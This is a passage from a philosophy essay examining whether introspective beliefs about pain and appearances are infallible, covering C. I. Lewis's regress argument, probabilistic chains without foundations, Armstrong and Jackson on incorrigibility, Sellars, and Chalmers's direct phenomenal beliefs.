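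In the earlier example, a patient cries "That hurts!" when the nurse touches him with cold cotton wool. A defender of the argument might say that it felt like pain to him, so it was pain. But we know from the example only that he believed he was in pain. The two sides disagree about whether he also had a painful feeling, and we cannot settle that by using the word "felt" for both the belief and the feeling.

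A sufferer's certainty does not show that beliefs about pain cannot be false, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who correctly believes that he has a headache. It says that if he is entitled to dismiss the suggestion that he has none, this is presumably because he is experiencing the headache, and that this experience explains his certainty. This seems right, but it applies only to a person who has a headache. Another person might have the same belief without having a headache, and his belief would lack that support even if he noticed no difference. So a true belief about a headache may be certain even though some beliefs about headaches are false. D. M. Armstrong argued in the 1960s that such false beliefs are possible because the belief and the pain are distinct states. Some philosophers reply that a belief about pain can contain the pain itself.

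A defender might instead claim certainty only for having an experience, not for any judgement about it. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis seems to have done this at times. William Connolly, in a thesis on Lewis, reports that he distinguished our awareness of what experience presents from our knowledge of objects, and treated that awareness as certain and as the foundation of that knowledge. If such awareness is not a judgement, it avoids error only because, like a groan, it can be neither correct nor mistaken. Wilfrid Sellars raised a related objection when he asked how something that is not a judgement could be a reason for one.

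Kripke's argument about pain shows that there are no illusions of pain like those of gold. Pyrites deceives people because it looks like gold, whereas a pain does not feel like something other than pain. A person who is wrong about being in pain must therefore have misjudged his experience, and Kripke's argument does not show that this is impossible.

### Lewis and the need for something certain

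Lewis had another argument, which does not depend on what pain or deception is like. He asked what our ordinary, uncertain knowledge requires, and wrote in 1946, "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain." His reasoning, which he had already given in *Mind and the World Order* (1929), was roughly this:

1. A claim about the world is at most probable, and only in relation to something that supports it.
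2. If its support is itself only probable, that needs support too.
3. If this went on for ever, the original claim would have a probability of zero.
4. Some claims about the world have a probability greater than zero.
5. So the support must end in something certain.

Lewis thought that justification ends in what experience presents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates his view with someone who believes he saw a plane and then learns that it was Superman. He has to give up the belief that he saw a plane, but on Lewis's view nothing can make him give up the claim that there was a blue and a red spot in the middle of his visual field.

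*Probability without certainty* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2005) separates three questions: whether there are basic beliefs, what they are like, and how other beliefs depend on them. Lewis's argument about probability concerns only the third. Even if it succeeded, it would not show that the certain beliefs were about appearances. Lewis had to add that no other beliefs could make the rest probable. Augustine's belief that he exists, for example, is certain, but it does not make any particular claim about planes probable.

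Hans Reichenbach and Nelson Goodman answered Lewis at a meeting in December 1951, and the *Philosophical Review* printed all three papers in 1952. Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, had been arguing with Lewis by letter since 1930, and Goodman was Lewis's former student. Susan Haack's *C. I. Lewis* (1985) reports that both critics thought a person's beliefs about his experience must be consistent with his other beliefs, and that Reichenbach mentioned the danger of wishful thinking. Haack adds that opticians ask patients how things look to them, but routinely repeat these tests in case the patient has reported wrongly. They also examine the eye directly to confirm the reports. This practice shows that people treat *reports* of appearances as open to checking. It is weaker evidence about *beliefs*, because a patient may misspeak or forget which lens came first.

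Goodman imagined a man who looks at a ripe apple in good light and judges that there is a blue spot in his visual field. A few seconds later he looks again and judges that the spot is red. If he is confident that neither the apple nor the light has changed, he may decide that his first judgement was wrong. Lewis could reply that the first judgement was certain when the man made it, whatever he thought later. Goodman thought this made certainty trivial, because nobody can withdraw any judgement at the moment of making it, whether it is about appearances or about planes.

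Goodman's example is good evidence that such judgements are not incorrigible, since a sensible person might give one up, but it doesn't show that they could be false. As the example of the schoolboy and his theorem showed, someone may have good grounds for correcting a belief that could not have been false. Likewise, the man with the apple might have been right about the blue spot and wrong to change his mind.

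Goodman's answer to the demand for certainty is more damaging. He agreed with Lewis that claims cannot all get their credibility from other claims, since connections between claims pass credibility on but do not create it. Some claims must therefore have some credibility to begin with, but they need not be certain, just as a witness can deserve some trust before anyone has checked his story. Lewis feared that Reichenbach offered only probabilities leaning against one another, and wrote that "unless some of them can stand up alone, they will all fall flat." Goodman could accept that some must stand up alone and still deny that any of them is certain.

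### A chain of probabilities with no certain start

Lewis argued that an endless chain of support would give a probability of zero. He multiplied together the probability of each claim in the chain given the next one. If each of these probabilities is 0.99, the product is about 0.37 after a hundred steps and less than 0.0001 after a thousand, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Bertrand Russell published a similar calculation in 1948, apparently without taking it from Lewis.

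The calculation leaves something out, which is that a claim may be true even if the claim that supports it is false. A bacterium is more likely to have some trait if its mother had it, but it may have the trait even if its mother did not. If A₁ is the first claim and A₂ the claim that supports it, the correct rule is

P(A₁) = P(A₁ | A₂) × P(A₂) + P(A₁ | not-A₂) × P(not-A₂)

where P(A₁ | A₂) is the probability of A₁ given A₂. Lewis had counted only the first half of the right-hand side. When Reichenbach pointed out the same mistake to Russell in a letter, Russell admitted it. Lewis did not think that the correction would help. He challenged Reichenbach to produce an endless chain whose first member had a definite probability other than zero, and Reichenbach died in 1953 without having done so.

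Peijnenburg and Atkinson, in *Grounds and limits*, returned to this challenge, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Probabilistic Regress*, give a chain that meets it. The figures in William Roche's review of *Fading Foundations*, the book to which that chapter belongs, make a convenient example. Suppose that each claim has a probability of 0.99 if the next one is true and 0.04 if it is false. Then

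P(A₁) = 0.99 × P(A₂) + 0.04 × (1 − P(A₂)) = 0.04 + 0.95 × P(A₂)

The same equation connects A₂ with A₃, A₃ with A₄, and so on. Substituting each into the one before gives, after n steps,

P(A₁) = 0.04 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹) + 0.95ⁿ × P(Aₙ₊₁)

The only unknown is the probability of the last claim in the chain, which appears in the final term. That term shrinks towards zero as n grows, whatever the probability is, because it is multiplied by 0.95ⁿ. The other terms add up to 0.04 ÷ 0.05, or 0.8. The first claim therefore has a probability of 0.8, although nothing in the chain is certain and the chain has no starting point.

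Finite chains show the same effect. The table compares chains whose last claim has a probability of 0.9 with chains whose last claim has a probability of 0.1.

| Steps from last claim to first | First claim, if the last has 0.9 | First claim, if the last has 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.895 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.890 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 0.860 | 0.381 |
| 50 | 0.808 | 0.746 |
| 99 | 0.801 | 0.796 |

With two steps, it matters a great deal whether the last claim is probable. With ninety-nine, it hardly matters at all.

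Lewis's arithmetic is correct in one special case, where a claim has no chance of being true if the next one is false. The 0.04 then becomes zero, and so does the probability of the first claim. For some other chains, the calculation gives no answer. If each claim is true exactly when the next one is, they all have the same probability, but the chain doesn't determine what it is. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that chains fail in this way only if their links approach this perfect match quickly enough as the chain goes on. They call these chains exceptional, and most chains are not like this.

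The result refutes step 3 of Lewis's argument, that an endless chain would always give a probability of zero, but it does not show where justification comes from. Someone could make up figures of 0.99 and 0.04 for a fairy tale, and the sum would still be 0.8. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that in real cases the figures come from observation and experiment. Roche points out that this answer assumes perception can justify claims about the world, so the result shows how to get more justification from what one already has. In *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support*, Roche considers whether endless chains conflict with the view that some beliefs are basic. They need not conflict with Goodman's version of that view, because a basic belief can have some credibility of its own and gain more from a chain.

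### Learning from a glimpse

A defender of Lewis might now argue from how people learn. On the simplest account, a person who learns that E is true raises the probability of E to 1 and gives every other claim H the probability that H previously had given E. If people always learn from experience this way, each experience must make some claim certain. A shopkeeper who glances at a piece of cloth by candlelight can hardly be certain that the cloth is green, so perhaps she is certain that it *looks* green to her.

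Richard Jeffrey, whose own example was a cloth seen by candlelight, proposed a rule that does not require this. The glance may simply change the probability of E to some new value short of 1. If the probabilities of H given E and given not-E stay the same, the new probability of H is

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) × P_new(E) + P_old(H | not-E) × P_new(not-E)

Suppose that before she looks, the shopkeeper thinks the cloth is as likely to be green as not. She thinks a green cloth has a 0.9 probability of selling tomorrow and any other cloth 0.3, so the probability of a sale is 0.6. Her glance raises the probability of green to 0.8. By Jeffrey's rule, the probability of a sale becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.78. She has learned something useful without becoming certain of anything, even of how the cloth looked. If she becomes certain that the cloth is green, the rule gives the same answer as the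 simple account.

Reichenbach similarly let reasoners start from a posit, a provisional assumption they can correct later. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2007), in *Reichenbach's Posits Reposited*, argue that one of his ways of using posits is equivalent to a form of Jeffrey's rule.

Jeffrey's rule takes the new figure of 0.8 as given and doesn't explain why the glance justified 0.8 rather than 0.6. A defender of Lewis may say that only the look of the cloth could justify it, and that the shopkeeper must therefore know how the cloth looks. Even if she must, she need not be infallible about it, because she can use a merely probable belief about the look to estimate the cloth's colour. Jeffrey's rule doesn't rule out that she is infallible about the look. But a reason for thinking so would have to come from the nature of her belief about the look, because her knowledge of the cloth doesn't require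 infallibility.

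## Objections to infallibility and the replies

The arguments of Augustine, Kripke and C. I. Lewis do not settle whether beliefs about appearances are infallible. In the 1960s several philosophers tried to show that such beliefs can be false. The most influential was D. M. Armstrong, who held that mental states are states of the brain. Jackson replied to him and others in *Is there a good argument against the incorrigibility thesis?* (Jackson, 1973). He wanted to show that nobody had refuted the claim that people are infallible about their own pains and after-images, but he did not try to prove it. As he stated the claim, if a person believes at a certain time that he is in pain at that time, it follows logically that he is in pain. Both Jackson and Armstrong used "incorrigible" to mean infallible.

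### Whether the belief could occur without the pain

Armstrong relied on a principle of David Hume's, that we can always conceive of one of two distinct things existing without the other. His argument runs:

1. A person's belief that he is in pain is one thing, and his pain is another.
2. If two things are distinct, either could exist without the other.
3. So a person could have the belief without the pain.
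4. His belief would then be false.

In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), Armstrong described introspection as the brain scanning itself. He thought that a mental state could no more be aware of itself than a man can eat himself up, so the scanning must be a different event from whatever it scans. Scanning can go wrong, so a man's fear might cause him to believe he is angry, much as a bush might cause a walker to believe there is a bear ahead. Armstrong thought that people who knew far more about the brain might one day be able to establish such mistakes.

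Jackson accepted step 1 because a pain may throb and be in someone's hand, while a belief may be correct or incorrect but does not throb. He denied step 2. A husband and his wife are different people, but a man cannot be a husband without having a wife. Colour and extension are also distinct, but nothing can be coloured without being extended in space. Langtry had already made the same reply in *Perception and corrigibility* (1970), using the example of John and the father of John.

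Barz (2021), in *The distinct existences argument revisited*, thinks philosophers have been too impressed by this reply. Nobody could have been Queen Elizabeth's husband if she had never existed, but Prince Philip, who was her husband, could have existed without her. Similarly, sunburn by definition comes from the sun, but that same damage to the skin could have had another cause. Barz takes Hume's principle to be about the things themselves, however we describe them, so husbands are no exception to it. He also takes "distinct" to mean that two things have no parts or members in common. Otherwise a set and one of its members would be an obvious exception, because the set could not exist without the member.

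Barz's reading is important if the pain and the belief are both brain states. Suppose a neurologist finds one pattern of activity, N1, that normally occurs when a man believes he is in pain, and another, N2, that normally occurs when he is in pain. She could presumably use an electrode to produce N1 without N2, and Jackson's example of the husband gives us no reason to doubt this. But Armstrong's conclusion follows only if N1 is still a belief that the man is in pain when N2 is absent. Perhaps a brain state is a belief about pain only because of its connections with other states, as Philip was a husband only because of his marriage. In that case, N1 without N2 might not be a belief about pain, and the man would not have believed anything false.

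David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, showed how this could happen. He suggested that words for mental states get their meaning from platitudes about what causes these states and what they cause. One such platitude might be that nobody believes he is in pain unless he is. If this platitude were important enough, and N1 ever occurred without N2, then N1 could not count as the belief, nor N2 as the pain. Lewis took no view on whether it is that important, and said that he did not know whether introspection is infallible. He also pointed out that in his theory the words for mental states either all apply to someone or none do, so the man with the electrode would no longer be in any mental state at all. This is hard to believe, since he can still do things that require thought, such as a crossword.

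Jackson's reply therefore survives, because two separate brain states may still be logically connected under the descriptions "belief that he is in pain" and "pain". But this connection may not help the man much. With N1 alone, he would still ask for aspirin and say that his hand hurt. Declining to call his state a belief spares him a false belief but leaves him no better off than if he had one. Langtry answered a similar worry by noting that we can establish who is President of the United States from what the electors and the Chief Justice did, without first checking who commands the armed forces, although the two offices go together. The man would need comparable evidence that his state was a genuine belief about pain, and it is hard to see what that could be other than the pain itself.

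Other philosophers reject step 1. Sydney Shoemaker argued that introspective beliefs are not distinct from the states they are about, though *Introspection and Distinctness*, an essay on his dispute with Armstrong, finds the relevant sense of "distinct" notoriously hard to pin down. Goldstick (2023) offers a particularly bold version in *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?* He holds that a sensation isn't a pain unless the person wants things to be different where it hurts. On his view, wanting something is being in a state that leads one to try to get it, and a person who believes, without any reasoning, that he has such a want will also try to satisfy it. Goldstick concludes that the belief can be the want, so believing without reasoning that one is in pain can amount to being in pain.

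This shows that the man wants relief, but Goldstick defines a pain as a *sensation* that someone wants to be rid of. A man might want to be rid of a sensation he wrongly believes he has, just as a landlord might want to evict a lodger without knowing that the lodger has already moved out. Goldstick claims only that the ordinary word "pain" has several senses and that infallibility holds for some of them. That may be true, but those senses would leave out much of what makes pain worth worrying about.

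### What certainty would show about the mind

Armstrong accepted that the mind is physical and concluded that introspection can go wrong. Bogardus (2011), in *What certainty teaches*, instead starts from the premise that some introspective beliefs are certain and concludes that people are not physical things like brains. Kurt Baier had argued in 1962 that materialism implies that people can be mistaken about being in pain, and many materialists agreed. Bogardus argues that materialism also implies that nobody can be certain of *any* introspective belief, which most of them would find much harder to accept. By "certain" he means that a person is entitled to hold the belief whatever further evidence turns up.

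His example is somebody who feels perfectly well and believes that he is not in fierce pain:

1. If he is a thing with parts, such as a brain, he cannot be certain that introspection is not a series of causes and effects spread out over time.
2. If introspection is such a series, he could get good evidence that he is in fierce pain at this very moment.
3. If he cannot be certain that something is false, he cannot be certain that anything it entails is false.
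4. So if he is a thing with parts, he cannot be certain that there could be no good evidence that he is in fierce pain.

To support step 2, Bogardus imagines that the brain contains a mechanism that detects what is in consciousness and produces a matching belief. A skilled surgeon could alter it so that it detected fierce pain but produced the belief "there is no fierce pain". If a man had good evidence that a surgeon had done this to him, he would have reason to think that he was in agony without believing it. Bogardus finds it far more credible that no evidence could show this than that he is a brain, so he concludes that he is a simple thing, without parts.

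Having no parts might not help, because a simple thing could also go through a series of states, each causing the next, and such a series could go wrong. Bogardus replies that the claim that he is simple doesn't force him to leave this possibility open, so he can use his certainty to rule it out. He thinks the materialist cannot do the same, because if people are brains, introspection might work through some mechanism, and nobody can rule that out just by thinking about it. This reply is consistent, but it shows that simplicity does not explain the certainty, since Bogardus has to assume that no evidence could ever count against his belief.

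A materialist can reasonably deny this. While he feels nothing, the man might be unable to take the surgeon's story seriously, but that could be merely psychological certainty. He might also have excellent grounds that fall just short of certainty in Bogardus's sense. Armstrong himself thought mistakes about pain could be logically possible even if they were impossible in practice. People can learn a great deal from beliefs that are only very probable, as in the example of the shopkeeper glancing at the cloth. So materialists can accept step 4 without much difficulty.

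Bogardus denies that all introspective beliefs are infallible, and his case does not depend on infallibility. He imagines holding a maroon sample in a paint shop and mistakenly believing that he is having an experience of scarlet. He also argues, as the coin-tossing pupil's case suggested, that a belief whose truth is guaranteed need not be certain for the person who holds it.

### Memory and learned concepts

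One objection is that describing an experience takes time. Armstrong asked what period "now" refers to in "I am in pain now." At the first word, the speaker can only predict how he will feel at the last, and at the last word he is relying on memory for how he felt at the first. Jackson replied that infallibility is a claim about what a person believes, not about the sentence he uses to express it. If both uses of "now" in "I believe now that I am in pain now" refer to the same moment, it doesn't matter how long the words take to say.

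Armstrong could object instead that a belief takes time to form. If a pain takes a tenth of a second to cause a belief, the pain might stop before the belief is complete. Jackson's reply about sentences does not answer this objection. But the objection assumes that the belief is a later effect of the pain, so it works only if Armstrong is right about introspection.

Armstrong also thought it odd that certainty should change its nature in a fraction of a second. Everyone agrees that "I was in pain a moment ago" could in principle be false, so why should "I am in pain" be any different? Jackson replied that we can be equally sure of two things without their being guaranteed in the same way. He was equally sure that his brown table had not turned brown in the last millionth of a second and that it was not both brown and not brown, but only denying the second would be a contradiction.

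Other philosophers argued that people can misclassify their sensations. For R. A. Imlay, believing that a sensation has some quality means believing that it belongs with other sensations that have it, and a person may misremember what those were like. The twentieth-century philosopher Don Locke argued similarly that to call something blue is to class it with such things as the deep sea and the summer sky, and that one can class it with the wrong things. Jackson replied that a person who believes his after-image is blue believes only that it is like any other blue things there may be, and he can hardly be wrong about that. He may be wrong about the colour of the deep sea, but that is a separate belief.

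J. H. Chandler put the objection as a dilemma. If a speaker uses "pain" with its established meaning, he relies on remembering that meaning correctly. If he defines the word as whatever he feels at the moment, he cannot be wrong, but he has not said anything informative. Jackson answered that believing one is in pain is different from believing that the word "pain" applies. A Frenchman who knows no English can believe that he is in pain without believing anything about that word. His belief need not involve a French word either, since a dog can presumably believe that it is in pain without having beliefs about words in any language.

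Jackson is right about words. A learner of English who confuses "bitter" with "sour" says something false without misjudging what he tastes. But the objection can also start from concepts. The Frenchman must be able to tell pains from itches and tickles, and the dog presumably needs a cruder version of that ability. Someone can have such an ability and still occasionally get a case wrong, as when a birdwatcher who knows what a finch is mistakes a sparrow for one. A defender of infallibility would have to explain why the concept of pain is different, and the example of the Frenchman does not show why. This does not prove that anyone ever misapplies the concept of pain to himself, since one might argue that it works differently from the concept of a finch.

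### If a person cannot be wrong, can he be right?

Armstrong took a further objection from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* and summed it up in the slogan "If you can't be wrong, you can't be right either." Success seems to require the possibility of failure. If nothing could count as a mistaken belief that one is in pain, then perhaps nothing counts as a correct one.

As Jackson spelled out, the slogan requires that if a person cannot believe something when it is false, he also cannot believe it when it is true. "I exist" is a plain counterexample because, as Augustine showed, nobody can believe it falsely, yet everyone who believes it is right. The counterexample works equally well if the slogan means that a correct belief would be *meaningless*, since a person's correct belief that he exists is not meaningless.

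Wittgenstein imagined a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, with nothing to go by except that it seems to him the same one again. If whatever seems right to him *is* right, Wittgenstein thought, we cannot speak of getting it right. This objection may apply only where seeming right is all there is to being right. "I exist" does not answer it, because a person's existence does not consist in its seeming to him that he exists. However, a defender of infallibility can say that pain does not consist in thinking one has it either, but is real in its own right, and that people cannot have the belief without the pain. There is then a fact for the belief to be right about, and the remaining difficulty is to show that the belief never occurs without the pain.

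### Cases that look like mistakes

The most direct way to refute infallibility would be to describe a mistake. In Don Locke's example, some people blindfold a man during an initiation and tell him they are going to brand him. He can hear and smell the poker heating up. They press ice against his stomach instead, and he screams. Normally he would soon realise what had happened, but if he dies of fright first, he seems to die believing that he feels intense heat when in fact he feels cold.

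Jackson first pointed out that ice might make the man feel heat. Cold objects can cause burning sensations, as dry ice does, and the man's terror might have the same effect. But he agreed that this need not happen, and then considered the case where the man feels only cold. In that case, Jackson said, the man believes that a hot poker is touching him and that hot pokers cause burning sensations. Together these beliefs entail that he has a burning sensation, but people do not believe everything their beliefs entail. A chess player may believe all the rules and know where the pieces are without believing that he can force checkmate in three moves.

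This is logically correct but not very convincing about the blindfolded man. The step from "a red-hot poker is touching me" to "I feel burning" is much shorter than the one to checkmate. By Alston's test, a person believes what he would sincerely assert if asked, and if asked in his last second what he felt, this man would quite likely have said that he was burning. Jackson could say that the question would have made him form a new belief, but that belief would still have been false. David Chalmers accepts that beliefs of this sort can be false, and claims infallibility only for a class of beliefs that are partly made of the experience itself.

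A less dramatic example leaves less room for dispute about what the person feels. Bogardus quotes John Pollock's observation that people often describe the shadows on snow as looking grey, because they assume that shadows are grey, when in fact the shadows look blue to them. If this is a mistake about the appearance, it comes from ordinary inattention, not from terror or from misunderstanding "grey" or "blue". A defender might answer that a person who has not looked closely believes only that the shadows *are* grey. This seems plausible for someone hurrying past, but less so for a person who answers "grey" when asked how the shadows look to him and then gets it right after trying to paint them. However, attending to the shadows the second time may have changed how they looked to him, so the case makes error plausible but does not prove that it occurred.

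A. J. Ayer thought that if he were shown two lines of nearly the same length, he might be unable to say whether either looked longer. He inferred that if he could be in doubt about this, he could also decide wrongly. Jackson replied that how the lines look may be indeterminate, so that neither looks longer but they do not look equal either. He gave a similar explanation of why we cannot say exactly how many speckles a hen seems to have.

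This explains Ayer's doubt without assuming that he has overlooked something, but it does not explain why he could not go on to make a mistake. Suppose he gets impatient and concludes that the left line looks longer. If neither line looked longer, he now has a false belief about how they look. To protect infallibility, Jackson would have to say that Ayer cannot really believe this, or that his believing it makes the left line look longer. Belief may sometimes have that effect, since expectations can affect what people see, but Jackson gives no reason to think it always must.

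J. L. Austin described another kind of doubt, in which someone tasting a fruit wonders whether this is quite the taste of pineapple or has too little bite, or someone looking at a colour suspects a hint of green that would rule out mauve. Jackson answered that the taster is unsure how this taste compares with the usual taste of pineapples. Similarly, someone with a red after-image may pick the wrong panel on a chart of numbered shades without being wrong about the colour of the image itself. Jackson argued that a thing could have that exact colour even if nothing else did, so having the colour cannot consist in matching something else. This answers Austin well on taste but less completely on colour, because someone who believes that his image has no green in it seems to believe something about the image alone.

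Scientists might try to settle such cases by examining the brain. Suppose they found one state that occurs whenever people believe they are in pain and another that occurs whenever people are in pain. If the first then occurred without the second, that would be strong evidence that someone had falsely believed he was in pain. Jackson agreed that this could happen, but denied that it would disprove infallibility. He compared the case to that of a brilliant and cautious mathematician whose word is excellent evidence. Even such a person might assert one theorem and deny another that follows from it, which would give us evidence for two claims that could not both be true.

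We know the mathematician has slipped because a proof shows that one theorem follows from the other, but no comparable proof shows that being in pain follows from believing that one is. If results of this kind kept turning up and no one found such a proof, it would be reasonable to conclude that the belief had been false. None of these cases quite provides the proof that Jackson asked for, that error is possible. But they make error easier to imagine than he allowed, and he offered nothing to show that it is impossible.

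### Sellars in the necktie shop

Wilfrid Sellars attacked the way philosophers wanted to use appearances. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he imagined John, a young man who works in a necktie shop and has seen ties only in daylight. He correctly says which ties are green and which are blue. After the shop gets electric light, John offers a customer, Jim, a tie that he calls green. Jim says it isn't and takes him outside, where they both see that it is blue. John wonders whether electricity changes the colour of ties, and Jim persuades him that it does not. Back under the lamp, John still wants to say "It is green," but he learns to say only that the tie *looks* green.

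According to Sellars, when a person says he *sees that* a tie is green, he describes his experience as containing a claim about the tie and also endorses that claim. When he says the tie *looks* green to him, he describes his experience as containing the same claim but does not endorse it. This explains why "looks green" seems so much safer than "is green." Examining the tie in daylight cannot refute him, because he has not said that it is green. This explanation does not require a special kind of object to be present to his mind.

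If Sellars is right, John could not start with knowledge of how ties look and infer their colours from it. To think that a tie looks green, he must already understand what it is for something to *be* green. Sellars thought John must also know something about the conditions in which people can tell colours by looking. Beliefs about appearances would then depend on knowledge of objects and lighting, and could not be an independent foundation.

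A foundationalist, who thinks that some beliefs have justification that does not come from other beliefs, can accept much of this. To believe that there is a mouse in the kitchen, a person must know what a kitchen is, but his reason for believing it may be just that he saw the mouse. Similarly, John may need to know about daylight to *understand* "the tie looks green", but his *reason* for thinking that it does need not include any fact about daylight. Sellars denied that this was enough, because he held that a report expresses knowledge only if the speaker knows that such reports are a reliable sign of what they report. This requirement seems to imply that small children, who have no opinions about reliability, do not know when they are in pain.

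The order in which John learned the words also matters less than it first appears. David Lewis, discussing Sellars's stories about the origins of words, noted that we could define a sensation of red as the state that red things normally cause, or define red as the property that normally causes this sensation. Both definitions could be correct, even though the two kinds of word could not both have come first. John had some reason to call the tie green on the first evening under the lamp. The obvious explanation is that it looked to him as green ties look in daylight, though he had not yet learned to say so. On the phenomenal use of "looks", he later learns to describe this shared look. *Renewed Acquaintance* (Gertler 2012) defends the view that people can know such qualities of their experience by acquaintance, that is, by direct awareness of them.

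Sellars can reply that being aware of a look is not the same as believing that it is the look of green things. He has a point, and infallibility depends on it. John may have a foundation in Goodman's modest sense, because his belief that the tie looks green can deserve some trust without support from other beliefs. But he could still misclassify a look he is aware of, as Pollock's observer may do with the shadows on the snow. To rule this out, the look would have to determine the content of his belief, not just cause it.

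## Beliefs that contain the experience they describe

A belief can hardly be wrong about something that is part of the belief itself. The clearest examples are thoughts about thoughts. Anyone who judges "I am now thinking that water is wet" has to think that water is wet, if only in passing, so the judgement is true whenever someone makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* compares this to writing, since nobody can write "I am thinking that water is wet" without also writing "water is wet". The philosopher Tyler Burge, who drew attention to such judgements in 1988, called them basic self-knowledge and took Descartes's "I am thinking" as their model.

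Burge used such beliefs to answer a puzzle about his own view that what a person thinks depends partly on her surroundings. Imagine a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition. When people there say "Water is wet", they are thinking about that other liquid. It may seem that a woman who knows no chemistry therefore cannot know what she is thinking. As *Deference and Self-Knowledge* explains, Burge replied that whatever determines the content of her thought about water also determines the content of her judgement about that thought. So on either planet, she is right about what she is thinking.

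Some philosophers doubt that being right in this way amounts to knowing. If somebody moved the woman from one planet to the other without her noticing, she would go on making true judgements of this kind, but she might not understand her own thoughts well enough to know what they were. The guarantee also covers only having a thought. A man who tells himself "I believe that my friend is innocent" must have the thought that his friend is innocent, but he may not believe it. Similarly, nobody can falsely judge "I am thinking that the honey seems bitter", but a person can make this judgement when the honey does not seem bitter to him. His belief could guarantee that the honey seems bitter only if it contained the taste.

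### Building a belief out of a taste

Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, argued that some beliefs contain experiences. He assumed what he calls phenomenal realism, the view that the physical facts alone are not enough to work out every truth about what experiences are like. His main example is Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has seen only black and white. When she finally sees a ripe tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.

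Mary could already think of "the quality that ripe tomatoes cause in people", identifying it by its usual cause. When she sees the tomato, she can also think of the quality as "this quality", whatever it may be. Neither concept captures what she has learned. Chalmers compares her to Jack, whose friend Jill promises to show him her favourite shape and then shows him a circle. Jack can think "Jill's favourite shape is this one", but recognising that this shape is a *circle* is a further thought. Mary likewise gains a concept, which Chalmers calls R, of what the quality is like in itself.

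He then imagines a physical duplicate of Mary whose experiences of red and green are swapped. When this woman first sees a tomato, she gains a concept of the quality that Mary would experience when seeing grass. Since the two women differ only in their experiences, the difference between their concepts seems to come from those experiences. Chalmers concludes that the quality is part of what makes R the concept it is, as if it filled a slot in the concept. He thinks this is the most natural account, though he does not claim to have refuted every alternative.

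For the man whose fever makes honey taste bitter, the account goes like this:

1. He attends to the taste in his mouth.
2. By attending to it, he forms a demonstrative concept, "this taste", which refers to whatever taste he is attending to.
3. From the same act of attention, he forms a direct phenomenal concept, T. The taste itself supplies its content, so T applies only to tastes of exactly that kind.
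4. He believes that this taste is T.
5. "This taste" refers to the taste that supplied the content of T, so his belief is true.

Chalmers calls this a direct phenomenal belief. His "Incorrigibility Thesis" is that no such belief can be false (he uses "incorrigible" to mean infallible). If the honey had tasted sweet to the man, T would have been a concept of sweetness, and he would have had a different belief, which would also have been true. Armstrong's argument from distinct existences does not apply, because the belief and the taste are not wholly distinct.

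The account also deals with several apparent mistakes. If a taste changes quickly, the content of T changes with it, so the belief is never out of date. If a frightened man takes ice for a hot poker, any direct concept he forms is a concept of cold, and his mistake is to apply his existing concept of heat. If a decorator attends to two slightly different shades of cream and judges them to be the same, Chalmers would say that she has formed two direct concepts, each correct for its own shade, and that her false belief is that the two concepts match.

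### How little the guarantee covers

"I am in pain" and "I am having a red experience" use concepts that the speaker already had, so they are not direct phenomenal beliefs, and Chalmers accepts that they almost certainly can be false. The concept may be relational, like "the quality that red things usually cause in me", or what he calls a standing concept, like the idea of red that Mary keeps after she returns to her black-and-white room. Standing concepts tend to be coarser than direct ones because people cannot remember an exact shade for long.

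| What the feverish man believes about the taste | Kind of concept he applies | Can he be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| It is the taste that quinine causes in most people | Relational | Yes |
| It is bitter, by the idea of bitterness he has kept from earlier tastes | Standing | Yes |
| It is T, where the content of T comes from this very taste | Direct | No |

Chalmers therefore thinks that Chisholm was wrong about which statements about appearances can be mistaken. A person who says "It looks red" in the phenomenal sense is not comparing the look with anything, but he can still be wrong if he is applying a standing concept.

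A belief that uses a direct concept can be false if the person applies the concept to an experience other than the one it was formed from. Suppose Mary sees red on both sides of her visual field, forms the concept R by attending to the left side, and then judges that the right side is R. Her judgement is true, and Chalmers thinks it arguably has the same content as one she could have formed from the right side alone. But it could have been false, because the right side might have been green. This makes it awkward to apply the usual definition of infallibility, on which S cannot believe p unless p is true. A belief that applies the concept to the experience it was formed from cannot be false, but Mary could have believed the same thing falsely by forming the belief another way.

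The guarantee does not extend to negative beliefs, because the belief that one is *not* in pain cannot be built out of a pain. The account also does not imply that experiences are self-intimating, meaning that anyone who has an experience must believe that he has it. People pay no attention to most of their experiences and form no beliefs about them.

Attention can also fail. Chalmers describes Nancy, who attends to a patch of colour in her experience that is one shade of red on the left and another on the right. She does not notice the difference and tries to single out "this shade". Nothing favours either shade over the other, so she singles out neither. She may still form a concept, perhaps of an intermediate shade that is not in her experience. In Chalmers's view, Nancy has no direct phenomenal belief and so is not a counterexample. But he admits that if she knew some philosophy, she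 might well think, mistakenly, that she had a direct phenomenal belief.

Nancy's case is a problem for the idea that a belief is certain if it comes from a method that could not have produced a false belief. If the method is to attend to a quality and form a concept from it, then as far as Nancy could tell, she followed it, yet she did not form a true belief. If the method is to attend *successfully*, it never fails, but people cannot always tell whether they are using it.

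Tim Bayne raised a similar worry about certainty. Chalmers thinks that people are acquainted with their experiences, as they are with nothing in the outside world, and that this may make some beliefs about experience certain. Bayne objected that acquaintance is not enough. The person must also, for example, be paying attention, and he cannot be certain that he is. Chalmers replied that a person can be certain of a taste without being certain that he is certain. This seems right, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether he has singled out a taste or failed to, as Nancy did.

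### Acquaintance without infallibility

Gertler agrees that an experience can be part of a judgement about it, but she does not claim that people are infallible about their experiences. She claims that *some* introspective judgements meet three conditions:

1. The judgement has a direct connection to the experience that makes it true, and the experience is not merely its cause.
2. The person's justification depends only on her conscious states at the time.
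3. This justification is stronger than that of any empirical judgement that fails either of the first two conditions.

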